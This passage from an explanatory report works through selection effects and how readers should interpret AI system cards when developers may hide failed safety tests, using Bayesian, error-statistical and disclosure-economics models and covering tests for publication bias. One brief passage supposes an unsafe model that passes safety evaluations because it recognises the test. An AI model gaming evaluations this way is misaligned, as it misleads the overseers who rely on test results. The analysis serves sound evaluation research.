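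Kotzen adds that the position requires people who have seen the same thing to draw different conclusions. A bystander is entitled to conclude that there was a plot, because the bystander was not guaranteed to see the prisoner alive after the shots. The prisoner is not entitled to conclude this, despite having the same information about the squad. It would be odd if the two could discuss the event fully and still have to disagree.

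A defender of Sober might answer that the prisoner differs from observers of the universe because he was alive before the shots and could have predicted what random fire would do. Kotzen addresses this objection with the example of a fertilised egg that doctors either stored carefully or threw around the laboratory. The adult who grew from the egg did not exist beforehand to make predictions, but still seems entitled to conclude that the doctors were probably careful.

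### Which background facts to hold fixed

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the angler should take the holes in the net into account. They disagree about what else belongs in the background, meaning the facts that a reasoner assumes when working out the probability of the evidence. Kotzen shows that this question is hard for anyone who wants to include all the facts about how the evidence was obtained, because one of those facts is that the angler caught a large fish. If he assumes that too, catching a large fish is certain whatever the pond contains, and by the same reasoning no catch could teach him anything.

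Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober's view rests on a confusion about which information to treat as background, and that it would rule out plainly correct everyday inferences. According to Kotzen, Weisberg would treat as background only conditional facts about what the person could not have observed. The prisoner may assume that if he observes anything after the shots, he will observe that he is alive, but he may not assume that he is alive. Since the conditional fact is true whether or not the marksmen meant to miss, assuming it leaves survival far more probable if they did.

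Kotzen prefers to assume nothing about the process and treats I as another piece of evidence. His rule compares the probability of E and I together under each hypothesis:

P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H).

For the prisoner, the first factor on the right is 1 with or without a plot, as Sober said. The second factor is the probability that he is alive to observe anything, which is much higher if the marksmen meant to miss. In Eddington's case, the second factor is the same for both ponds, since the angler was equally likely to bring a coarse net to either. Kotzen's rule therefore gives the same answer as the simpler rule, which may explain why the simpler rule looked right.

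Under Kotzen's rule, a system card that reports a pass is still evidence, even if the developer publishes only passes. Let E be the statement that the reported result is a pass, and let I be the statement that the developer reported a result under a rule of publishing only passes. The first factor, the probability of E given I, is 1, and on its own it would make the card worthless. The second factor is the probability that the developer had something to report, which is 0.93 for the 5% developer and 0.06 for the 8% developer in the table above. Weisberg's approach gives the same figures, because it lets the reader assume only that if the developer reports a result, the result will be a pass.

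Readers usually have the system card in hand before they think about probabilities, which raises what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. If the background includes everything a person already knows, then nothing they already know can support any hypothesis. Bradley mentions this problem and accepts the usual solution, which is to set the known fact aside and ask how probable it would have been given the rest of the background. For a system card, the reader has to ask how likely this developer was to publish a pass, as if the card had not yet come out.

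The choice of method is sometimes informative too. Kotzen imagines a research assistant who knows whether large or small fish are more common in a pond and wants the angler to catch the more common kind. He hands over a coarse net if most of the fish are large and a fine one if most are small. The coarse net guarantees a large fish, so the catch adds nothing. But an angler who knows how the assistant chooses can infer from the coarse net that most of the fish are large. Similarly, a developer that has seen its results before deciding how to report them may reveal something by its choice, although it has reasons to conceal information that the assistant does not.

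### Losing observers and losing reports

Bostrom separates two kinds of bias that this report has so far discussed together. In the first, an instrument samples only part of what is there, as a fishing net does. The *Literary Digest*'s poll before the 1936 American election had this bias. The magazine took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, missed many poorer voters, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose an election he won by a landslide. Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for the second kind, in which the evidence depends on somebody being there to have it.

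Arguments about human extinction involve the strict kind of observation selection. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas cites a claim by Max Tegmark and Bostrom that life's survival for nearly four billion years does not show that natural catastrophes are rare, because no species can observe anything but its own survival so far. Thomas argues against the idea that survival hides the danger in this way. The dispute is difficult for the same reason as the prisoner's case, because people must decide what they can infer from their own existence.

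A reader of system cards does not have this difficulty. The reader will be alive whether the chatbot gave 4 unsafe answers or 16, and so is in the same position as the bystander at the execution. Even the rule that Kotzen attributes to Sober allows a bystander to draw the inference, so the unsettled part of the firing-squad dispute matters little for published test results. The lesson about background facts still applies. If a reader could have noticed that a report was missing, the report's existence should not count as given.

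Suppose developers publish only passes. A hospital that has chosen a chatbot and looks for its safety results might find none, so finding a pass is informative to the extent that weak developers would have had nothing to show. An analyst who picks a result at random from a collection of published ones, however, can only find a pass. Bostrom imagines using telepathy to ask all the intelligent beings in the cosmos whether life evolved on their planets. All of them would say yes, however rare life is. Their answers become informative only if we know how many beings replied and how many planets there are. Likewise, the analyst needs to know how many developers ran tests and how many of them published.

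The firing squad example can mislead because the prisoner faces only one volley. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that random fire spares one prisoner in a hundred, that 1,000 prisoners face separate squads on the same day, and that a newspaper interviews one survivor. Either every squad had secret orders to miss, or every squad fired at random. Random fire would have spared about ten prisoners, so the newspaper would almost certainly have had a survivor to interview even without secret orders, and its readers learn almost nothing from the interview about whether there were any.

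Learning the survivor's name doesn't help them. If the newspaper picks a survivor at random, its chance of interviewing any particular prisoner is about one in a thousand in both cases. The survivor's sister, who was waiting for news only of him, has much better evidence. She would have received bad news 99 times in 100 if the squads had fired at random.

The interview can still be strong evidence about one squad. Suppose there was no common order and one squad in ten independently decided to miss. About 109 prisoners would survive, 100 of them because their squads had spared them, so the interviewed man's squad probably missed on purpose. Because the newspaper chose a survivor, his survival doesn't show how most squads behaved, but it is still evidence about his own. The buyer's question differs from the regulator's in the same way.

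A developer with twenty configurations is more like the newspaper than the prisoner. If it names one configuration before testing and promises to publish that result whatever it is, its readers are in the sister's position.

Both kinds of loss can occur together. Bostrom quotes a story from Francis Bacon about a man in a temple who saw pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. When asked whether he now acknowledged the gods' power, he asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned after their vows. The drowned could not pay for a picture, and the temple had little reason to display one. A start-up that collapses after its only model fails may likewise publish nothing, even if it had intended to publish everything.

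### The same words under different rules

The Monty Hall problem shows how much an inference can depend on a reporting rule, even when the report is true. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant introduced the problem to a wide public in 1990 and received thousands of letters, many from mathematicians who insisted that her answer was wrong (Rosenthal, 2005, *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*). A contestant on a game show chooses one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host opens another door, shows a goat, and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door.

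Suppose the contestant chose door 1 and the host has opened door 3. The chances depend on how the host came to open it.

| How the host behaves | Car behind door 1 | Car behind door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| He opens door 2 or 3 at random, and it happens to show a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He opens a door only if the contestant has already chosen the car | 1 | 0 |

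In all three rows, the contestant sees a goat behind door 3, but the effect of switching differs. In the first row, the host chooses at random when he could open either door. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the contestant should switch. In the second row, he would have opened door 3 half the time in either case, so switching makes no difference. In the third row, switching always loses.

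Fallis and Lewis say the popular shortcut arguments about this puzzle leave out some of the relevant evidence, and that the solver has to ask how likely the total evidence is under each hypothesis. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) credits Glenn Shafer with explaining the underlying error in 1985. A person who learns a fact also learns that this fact was the one that reached them. To reason correctly, they need to know what else might have reached them.

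Selection rules are easy to describe too loosely. Rosenthal used "Monty Fall", a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the host opens a door by accident, to show how the odds change. *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* (2014) argues that his version is logically equivalent to the original puzzle and offers a different one in which the chances are even. Specialists can disagree about what a few sentences imply in a puzzle with three doors, so a vague line about "selected results" in a system card is unlikely to settle what readers should infer.

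A safety report can reproduce the puzzle exactly. In an invented example, a developer tests a chatbot on jailbreaks, long conversations and requests in foreign languages. A regulator has confirmed that the chatbot failed exactly one of the three tests, and before reading the report, a customer thinks each test is equally likely to be the failed one. For security reasons, the developer never publishes jailbreak results. It publishes one of the other two results, reporting that the chatbot passed the test of long conversations.

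If the developer had decided before testing to print that result whatever it was, the failure is equally likely to be in jailbreaks or in foreign languages. If it looked at both of the results it was free to publish and printed a pass, choosing at random if both were passes, the failure is in jailbreaks with probability one third and in foreign languages with probability two thirds. The customer should be more suspicious of the foreign-language test because the developer could have published its result and didn't. The missing jailbreak result is no reason for extra suspicion, since the developer would have withheld it in any case.

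## What a reader can infer when failed attempts may be hidden

Readers of a system card usually don't know how many attempts came before a published pass, unlike the customer in the jailbreak example, who knew how many tests the developer had run. These readers have to judge the pass from what they know or suspect about how the developer works.

### One pass with three histories

Suppose a developer has a new training method that is equally likely to be good or bad. In this invented example, a good method produces safe models 50% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The developer tests each model it trains, and 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe models pass. In the earlier example of a developer that discards failures and trains again, the reader knew how often a random candidate was aligned. Here the reader doesn't know how good the method is, so each failure is evidence that the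 method is bad.

The first step is to work out how often each method produces a pass, and how many of those passes are genuine.

| Method | Safe and passes | Unsafe and passes | Any pass | Safe among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Bad | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 | 0.116 | 15.5% |

Suppose the developer made one attempt and the model passed. The two methods were equally likely beforehand, so the chance that the method is good is now 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.116), or 81%. The chance that the model is safe is 0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.155, or about 76%.

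Now suppose the developer reports that nine models failed before the tenth passed. A good method produces this sequence with probability 0.5⁹ × 0.5, or 0.00098. A bad method produces it with probability 0.884⁹ × 0.116, or 0.038. The chance that the method is good falls to 2.5%. The chance that the tenth model is safe is then 0.025 × 0.90 + 0.975 × 0.155, or about 17%.

Finally, suppose the reader knows that the developer trains new models until one passes, but not how many it trained. Both methods eventually produce a pass with probability 1, so the chance that the method is good stays at 50%. The chance that the model is safe is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.155, or about 53%.

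| What the reader knows | Method is good | This model is safe | Next model is safe, before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| A pass on the only attempt | 81% | 76% | 41% |
| Nine failures, then a pass | 2% | 17% | 3% |
| A pass after an unknown number of attempts | 50% | 53% | 26% |

A pass when the number of attempts is hidden still doubles the chance that this model is safe, because under either method a safe model was nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. But the pass is not evidence about the method, so the next model is no more likely to be safe than before. A pass on the only attempt is evidence about both the model and the method, which is why it raises the chance that this model is safe to 76%, compared with 53% when the number of attempts is hidden.

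Few developers can keep retrying forever. If this developer would have given up after ten attempts, a bad method would have produced a pass only 71% of the time, so a published pass is slight evidence for the method and raises the chance that the model is safe to 59%. If such a developer announced a test programme and then published nothing, the method would almost certainly be bad.

The reader may also not know whether the developer made a single attempt, and would have stayed silent after a failure, or retried until something passed. If the two are equally likely before the result is seen, the answer is 58%, which is closer to the 53% for retrying than to the 76% for a single attempt. This is because the pass is itself evidence of retrying, since a single attempt would have succeeded only 31% of the time.

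### Filtered evidence

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the reader's problem through a clever arguer who wants to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. Every sign the arguer mentions, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds, is valid evidence. Yet if you just add up the signs you are told about, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make you believe anything.

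Yudkowsky's smaller example is a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased toward heads could then be almost anything, depending on how they chose which flips to report. Three possible reporting rules give the following results.

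| How the speaker chooses | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Always reports flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 89% |
| Picks three heads at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails. The same true sentence can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion or strong evidence for the opposite one, depending on the speaker's rule. Yudkowsky concludes from this, as from the Monty Hall problem, that the listener must take the speaker's procedure into account.

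In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the important moment is when the arguer stops. Each new point raises the listener's confidence a little, because it rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer. When the arguer says "therefore", confidence drops, because no more points are coming. Similarly, a system card that lists three passed tests is more reassuring to a reader who expected two than to one who expected ten.

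Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea to dismiss unwelcome evidence. A person who says "that argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it" is ignoring a blue stamp that really is on the box. Similarly, a reader who ignored the pass would stay at 26% instead of moving to 53%. Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing two sides, each with a motive to present what the other leaves out. A system card usually has no opposing side with the same access to the developer's records.

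### Does the number of attempts matter?

All the calculations so far depend on how probable the reader's information is under each hypothesis. According to the likelihood principle, the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, contains all the information in the data once the statistical model is settled. *Intentions (in your head)* (2018), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, states the principle in this form, though Mayo rejects it.

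The invented chatbot can show what is at stake. Suppose one tester decides to send 200 harmful requests and gets 6 unsafe answers. Another decides to continue until the sixth unsafe answer, which happens to arrive on request 200. If θ is the true failure rate, the probability of each result is a constant times

θ⁶ (1 − θ)¹⁹⁴.

The constants differ, but they cancel when we compare two values of θ. A rate of 2% is 1.7 times as well supported as a rate of 5% in both cases, so by the likelihood principle the two testers have the same evidence.

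The two testing plans have different error probabilities, meaning how often each would mislead if used repeatedly. Under the fixed plan, a chatbot with a 5% failure rate would give 6 or fewer unsafe answers in 200 requests 12% of the time. Under the other plan, the same chatbot would take 200 or more requests to reach its sixth unsafe answer only 6% of the time. At the common 10% limit, only the second result is statistically significant, although both testers saw 6 unsafe answers in 200 requests.

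Mayo thinks error probabilities matter because of what she calls severity. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error had there been one. Mayo (2024) calls good long-run performance necessary but not sufficient for severity. She objects to selective reporting and cherry-picking because the researcher has not done a good job, in the case at hand, of avoiding the ways the data could mislead. According to Rubin's (2025) description of Mayo's work, these practices lower a test's severity by raising the probability that a wrong hypothesis passes.

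In the running example, the claim being tested is that the method is good. If the developer makes one attempt, a bad method would have failed with probability 88%, which is a fairly severe test. If the developer makes up to ten attempts, that probability falls to 29%. If the developer retries until something passes, a bad method can't fail, so the claim has not been tested. Readers who use likelihood ratios reach the same conclusion about a pass when the number of attempts is hidden, because its likelihood ratio is 1, which means it provides no evidence.

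The two approaches still answer different questions. The 76%, 53% and 17% figures depend on the assumption that half of all such methods are good, while severity requires no such assumption. Severity measures how well a procedure tested a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Mayo (2025) agrees with her critics that much of the dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians is about whether error probabilities should matter after the data have been observed.

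The strongest formal argument for the likelihood principle comes from Allan Birnbaum, who claimed in 1962 to derive it from principles that users of error probabilities already accept. One of these is that if a coin toss decides which of two instruments a scientist uses, only the instrument actually used matters. Mayo criticized the derivation in *Statistical Science* in 2014, and several statisticians responded. The dispute isn't settled, and Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs*, mentions a recent book whose author does not seem convinced by her criticism. By 1969 Birnbaum himself had doubts, writing that the likelihood concept gave no useful way to appraise or control the probability of misinterpreting evidence.

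### Stopping early and throwing data away

People on both sides of this dispute sometimes talk about "trying and trying again", which can mean two different practices. A team can keep adding data to one test and stop when the total looks good, or it can discard a whole test and start another.

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 5% and the team checks its results after every 200 requests. If the team keeps every answer and publishes as soon as the overall failure rate is 3% or less, its chance of ever publishing is about 14%. That is barely more than the 12% for a single test, because the overall rate moves towards 5% as answers accumulate. If the team instead deletes each batch that exceeds 3% and publishes the first that passes, its chance of a pass within twenty batches is 93%, the same as with twenty separate configurations, and it will eventually get a pass if it keeps testing.

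Adding data is more misleading when the team is aiming for statistical significance rather than a fixed 3%, because the gap needed for significance shrinks as the sample grows. A team that stops as soon as its total is significantly below 5% will eventually stop, with probability 1, even if the true rate is exactly 5%. Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) describes the general version of this example, which the statistician David Cox thought was enough to refute the likelihood principle. Anyone who ignores the stopping rule can always find evidence against a true hypothesis by collecting enough data.

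The principle can be partly defended when the two rates being compared, such as 2% and 5%, are named in advance. The chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 9 in favour of the wrong rate is then at most one in nine, however the team decides when to stop. Continuing to test therefore can't guarantee strong evidence for a particular false rate. Cox's example is a problem for the principle when the analyst chooses the rival rate after seeing the data, by taking whichever fits best.

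The likelihood principle allows a team to ignore its plans about when to stop, but it doesn't excuse deleting failed batches, because it concerns all the data the team obtained. An analyst who follows the principle must include the deleted batches. A reader who can't see them must instead calculate how probable the published report was under the developer's procedure.

A developer might pass on the first attempt, show a complete record, and admit that it would have retried after a failure. By the likelihood calculation, the model still has a 76% chance of being safe, because no retry took place. Mayo argues that such an admission could be a reason to audit the researcher more strictly in future, but that it doesn't alter the warrant for the inference actually reached. She rejects some critics' view that error statistics must penalize researchers for what they might have done. Mayo does count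 a stopping rule that was part of the test, and a plan to retry may be hard to distinguish from a willingness to retry. When the record is hidden, however, the reader must rely on the developer's likely habits, and the probability that the model is safe is again 53%.

### Why silence should give a weak developer away

In 1843, Antoine Augustin Cournot described a person who learns the result of an experimenter's analysis but not how many attempts came before it (quoted in Ottaviani, 2024, *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*). Economists have since asked whether the developer might disclose the missing information voluntarily.

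*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the best-known reason to expect this. In its model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them or be vague, but he can't lie. Buyers know he wants to sell as much as possible.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Five developers have each run one test, and everyone knows that they have. Their chatbots gave unsafe answers to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of requests. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average of 3% for each, so the developers with 1% and 2% would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume 4% for the three silent developers, which would give the 3% developer a reason to publish. The remaining two would average 4.5%, so the 4% developer would publish too. The last developer could stay silent, but buyers would infer that its rate is 5%.

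Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman never sends a report that leaves buyers with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. Buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so if some of his reports made them too optimistic, others would have to make them too pessimistic. He never sends reports that make them too pessimistic, so none of his reports mislead them.

By the same reasoning, developers in the running example would reveal how many attempts had failed if they could prove the number. A model that passed on its first attempt has a 76% chance of being safe. The chance is 68% after one earlier failure, 59% after two, and 48% after three. A developer whose model passed first time would publish its count so that readers put the chance at 76% instead of the 53% they assign when the count is hidden. Developers with one failure would then publish too, and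 so on, until readers took a missing count as a sign of many failures.

The argument requires that buyers can verify claims such as "I have reported everything I know", a strong assumption that Milgrom states openly. He suggests that a model of concealment could let the number of data points vary without buyers being able to check it, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

Milgrom examines a buyer who has time to look at only a few of a salesman's data points. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. A buyer who sees the best three of twenty results can correct for the selection this way, provided the buyer knows there were twenty.

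### When nobody can check the count

A developer can prove that it ran a test by publishing the result, but it is much harder to prove that it did not run nine others. If a developer that passed the first time says so, a developer with nine failures can make the same claim. Readers therefore cannot use the claim to tell the two apart, and they judge both at 53%. The first developer is worse off because it cannot prove its record, and the second benefits.

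Shishkin (2023) studies a simple form of this problem. A sender looks for hard evidence and obtains it only with some probability. A sender who finds unfavourable evidence can pretend to have found none, and a sender who really found none can't prove it. In the example of the five developers, suppose each failure rate is equally likely and only half of all developers have run a test. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent developer has no result or is hiding a bad one. If developers with rates of 4% and 5% hide them, the silent group has an average rate of 3.4%, so those developers benefit from silence, while developers with rates of 3% or less still prefer to publish.

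Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, asks what happens when readers can't see how much research a biased sender has done. In Henry's equilibrium the sender discloses everything it found, similar to Milgrom's result, but it has to do more research than it would if readers could watch, and it is strictly worse off. This is likely because readers expect a certain amount of testing and treat any shortfall as hidden bad news, so a sender that wants to look honest has to do the expected amount. Since the extra research may benefit everyone else, Henry finds that a law requiring full disclosure can do harm by removing the reason for it. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, and mandatory disclosure looks better there.

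*Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an agent who runs imperfect tests one after another in private and can hide the unfavourable results. If the tests are accurate enough, the agent can still persuade a decision maker by showing many favourable results. If the decision maker can receive only a limited number of them, persuasion becomes impossible when the agent has too much at stake.

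In the running example, suppose the developer tests one model repeatedly, each run costs one unit of money, and the errors in different runs are independent. An unsafe model needs ten runs on average for each pass, while a safe one needs 1.1. If a release is worth 20 units, the developer of an unsafe model would pay for one pass but not for five, which would cost 50 on average. Five passes would therefore be convincing even though the reader can't see the failures. If a release is worth 100 units, the reader would need to see more than ten passes, and one who is willing to look at only five can't be convinced. For a company about to launch a flagship model, a release is probably worth far more than another test run costs.

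This also depends on the errors being independent. If an unsafe model passes one run because it recognises the test, it will probably pass the next fifty as well, so getting fifty passes will take little more than fifty runs.

The count may matter less if readers know how much testing was possible. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender that runs one public experiment and may then run others in private. If readers know that the sender can run at most ten more, the sender can show that it hid nothing by running ten and publishing them all, even if they are uninformative. The sender's credibility can suffer only if readers are unsure of the maximum. When readers are almost certain of it, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does nearly as well as if it could promise not to run any private experiments.

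How suspicious a missing result is also depends on what the developer could gain from another test. One of Dai and colleagues' examples can be applied to a hospital that rejects a chatbot if it thinks the chance of safety is below one third, runs a small trial if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and adopts it fully above that. Suppose a public test puts the hospital's estimate at one half. The developer could privately run a decisive second test and publish it only if it showed the chatbot was safe. The hospital knows this, so the lack of a second result counts against the developer. If the public test instead puts the estimate at three quarters, the hospital already adopts the chatbot fully, so the developer has no use for a second result and its absence is not suspicious.

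All these models assume that readers reason correctly about what they are not shown. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, note that businesses disclose little voluntarily. They conclude from their experiments that the main reason is that consumers make a basic mistake in interpreting withheld information. If readers of system cards are also too trusting, a developer with a poor record loses less by withholding it than Milgrom's theory suggests.

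### When a selected result is more informative

Selection can leave readers better or worse off. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with an evaluator who sees the highest of several. The second evaluator makes better decisions if the random error in each result follows a normal distribution, but worse ones if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

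Selection raises the reported result, which the evaluator can correct for by requiring a higher score. It also changes how much the result varies by chance. With normal errors, the best of ten results varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single result, because extreme values are rare and the best results cluster together. With exponential errors, it varies about 1.2 times as much.

Suppose all of a chatbot developer's configurations have the same true failure rate, either 2% or 5%. Each test has 200 requests, and results are independent. A buyer sees one published failure count and wants to accept only about one in twenty of the developers whose true rate is 5%.

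| Published count | Highest count the buyer accepts | 2% developers accepted | 5% developers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 5 | 79% | 6% |
| Lowest of 20, and the buyer knows it | 2 | Above 99% | 5% |
| Lowest of 20, and the buyer believes it is one planned test | 5 | Above 99% | 72% |
| First count of 6 or fewer, and the buyer knows it | 3 | 48% | 7% |

A buyer who knows that the count is the lowest of twenty makes better decisions than a buyer who sees one planned test, because the lowest count retains some of the information from all twenty tests. But the buyer has to lower the limit from 5 unsafe answers to 2, because the old limit would accept most of the weak developers. Publishing all twenty counts would help the buyer even more. The benefit would be smaller if the tests shared prompts.

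The last row shows a developer that retries until it passes. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation, because the evaluator sees only results beyond a cutoff. They show that with normally distributed errors, truncation harms the evaluator, even though picking the maximum helps. The buyer in that row knows the developer's rule exactly and still rejects half of the safer developers. When a developer stops at its first pass, a reader can learn little from the published count about how hard that pass was to get.

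## Detecting selection in published results and correcting for it

A large set of published results can reveal selection that no single result would show. Researchers in medicine, economics and political science have developed tests for such selection, most of which use only the published results.

| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Excess test | Are there more favourable results than honest testing would produce? | The number of results, and the chance that each honest test turns out favourable |
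| Caliper test | Do results crowd just inside a threshold? | Many exact results on both sides of a known threshold |
| P-curve | Do the favourable results reflect a real effect, even if others are missing? | An exact p-value for each favourable result |
| Tests of the whole curve | Could unselected results have this distribution, whatever the true effects are? | Hundreds or thousands of exact results |
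| Funnel plot | Are small, unfavourable studies missing? | Estimates of the same quantity from studies of different sizes |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, so a significant result is the counterpart of a pass in a safety test.

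### Too many passes

In 2007, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a test for an excess of significant findings. The analyst estimates each study's probability of reaching significance, adds these up to get the expected number of significant results, and compares it with the number of significant results published.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each honest safety evaluation would pass with probability 0.8. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2.4% would pass about that often on the running example's test, which allows at most 6 unsafe answers to 200 requests. If the results are independent, twelve evaluations would all pass with probability 0.8¹², or about 7%, so twelve straight passes are only mildly suspicious. Thirty would all pass with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, which is very unlikely to be luck. These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed 0.8.

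| Chance that an honest evaluation passes | Twelve out of twelve | Thirty out of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 21% |

Analysts usually have to estimate this chance from the published results. If selection has inflated those results, the expected number of passes will be too high and the test may miss the selection. In the antidepressant case, the FDA's files, but not the journals, showed that only about half of all the trials were positive. At that rate, the probability of getting 48 or more positive results among the 51 published ones by luck is less than one in a billion.

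The test can also raise a false alarm when results are not independent. If one company runs twelve similar evaluations on one model, the model may pass or fail nearly all of them together. If it always passed or failed all of them together, twelve passes would occur 80% of the time.

### Crowding just inside the threshold

In 2008, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra introduced the caliper test, which compares the number of results just above a threshold with the number just below it. As the blog Replication Index explains, for a test statistic with a significance threshold of 1.96, a 10% caliper counts the results between 1.764 and 1.96 and those between 1.96 and 2.156. Without selection, the two counts should be about equal, and the chance that 16 or more of 20 results in the caliper would fall above the threshold is 0.6%. Gerber and Malhotra found strong evidence of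 publication bias in leading journals of political science and sociology.

The equal split is an approximation, and it works poorly for small counts of unsafe answers. If the invented chatbot had a true failure rate of 2%, evaluations of 200 requests would give 5 or 6 unsafe answers about three times as often as 7 or 8, even without selective reporting. An analyst who expected equal numbers would mistake this difference for crowding. The test needs results on a fine scale, so that a narrow band on each side of the threshold contains many of them.

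If developers publish no failures, the band on the failing side of the threshold is empty. The caliper test will then detect selection once enough passes fall near the threshold, but a reader could already see that from the missing failures.

### What the spread of passes can reveal

The p-curve, which Uri Simonsohn and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only significant results. If there is no real effect, p-values between 0 and 0.05 are all equally likely, whereas a real effect makes very small values more common than values just under 0.05. In the simplest version, the analyst uses a binomial test to check whether more than half of the significant p-values are below 0.025.

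The p-curve works even if researchers have discarded every nonsignificant result, because this doesn't change the relative frequencies of the p-values that remain. It can therefore test for a real effect despite selection, but it is poor at detecting the selection itself. Many p-values clustered just below 0.05 would suggest that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant.

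The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. The next table shows how often a published pass would have 5 or 6 unsafe answers, the two highest counts that still pass.

| True failure rate | Share of passes with 5 or 6 unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 8% | 91% |

These shares are the same whether the developer ran one test or kept retrying until it passed. A collection of narrow passes therefore suggests weak chatbots, however many failures the developers discarded. But if a developer whose chatbot gives unsafe answers 5% of the time runs twenty tests and publishes only the lowest count, the share of its passes with 5 or 6 unsafe answers falls from 79% to 55%, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

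### Testing the whole curve

P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the ones that look best. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) prove that, for most common statistical tests, the p-curve (the distribution of p-values across studies) never rises as p increases and has no jumps when there is no p-hacking, whatever the true effects are. A hump just below 0.05 is therefore a sign of selection.

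Reporting the smallest of several independent p-values leaves no such hump. If *g* is the height of the honest curve at *p*, and *G* is the share of honest p-values below *p*, the curve for the smallest of *M* values has height

*M*(1 − *G*)ᴹ⁻¹ × *g*.

This curve still falls smoothly, so tests that only check for a rise can't detect the selection. But Elliott and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the height of a curve without selection for the widely used t-test. Suppose there are no real effects and every researcher publishes the smallest of ten p-values. Without selection, the curve would be flat with height 1. With it, the height at p = 0.05 is 10 × 0.95⁹, or 6.3, which exceeds the limit of 3.9 at that point for one-sided t-tests.

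Elliott and colleagues' results on real data depended heavily on rounding. They applied six tests to 49,838 p-values from 640 papers in three economics journals, and four of the tests found signs of p-hacking. But 427 of the underlying statistics were exactly 2, which gives a p-value of 0.046, probably in part because authors had rounded them. When they used a version of the data with randomly redrawn values in place of the rounded ones, none of the six tests found signs of p-hacking in the full sample. Rounding could also make different safety results look the same. On a test of 200 requests, 5 and 6 unsafe answers both become 3% if a developer rounds to whole percentages.

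### Selection that leaves no trace

Some selection is undetectable even with unlimited data. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, gives the example of a researcher who obtains two results about the same effect and reports the larger. Each result is the true effect plus a random error, so the reported figure is the true effect plus the larger of two errors. If the true effects across studies and the errors both follow the same normal distribution, the published figures have the same distribution as those from a literature without selection but with larger true effects. In that second literature, the true effects are distributed like the larger of two errors in the first, and the errors like the first's true effects, so no test on the published figures can tell the two apart.

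Faridani extends this to the best of *k* results. Selection leaves no trace if the true effects include normally distributed variation with a variance, in units of the squared standard error, of at least

(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/*k*),

where ρ is the correlation between the results. A test of 200 requests has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when the failure rate is near 5%. If every developer published the lowest of twenty independent counts, the selection would therefore be undetectable if developers' true rates followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points or more. This is an approximation, since counts of unsafe answers are not exactly normal.

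Researchers who try again only when their first result misses the threshold create a jump in the curve of reported results at that threshold. Honest reporting produces a curve without jumps, so this habit is always detectable with enough data.

Small amounts of selection are also hard to detect. Faridani shows that, when true effects vary over a continuous range, no valid test has useful power unless the share of selective reporters is large compared with 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of published results. For 100 results, 1/√*n* is 10%. So if a test finds no selection in a literature where true effects vary this way, that is only weak evidence of honest reporting.

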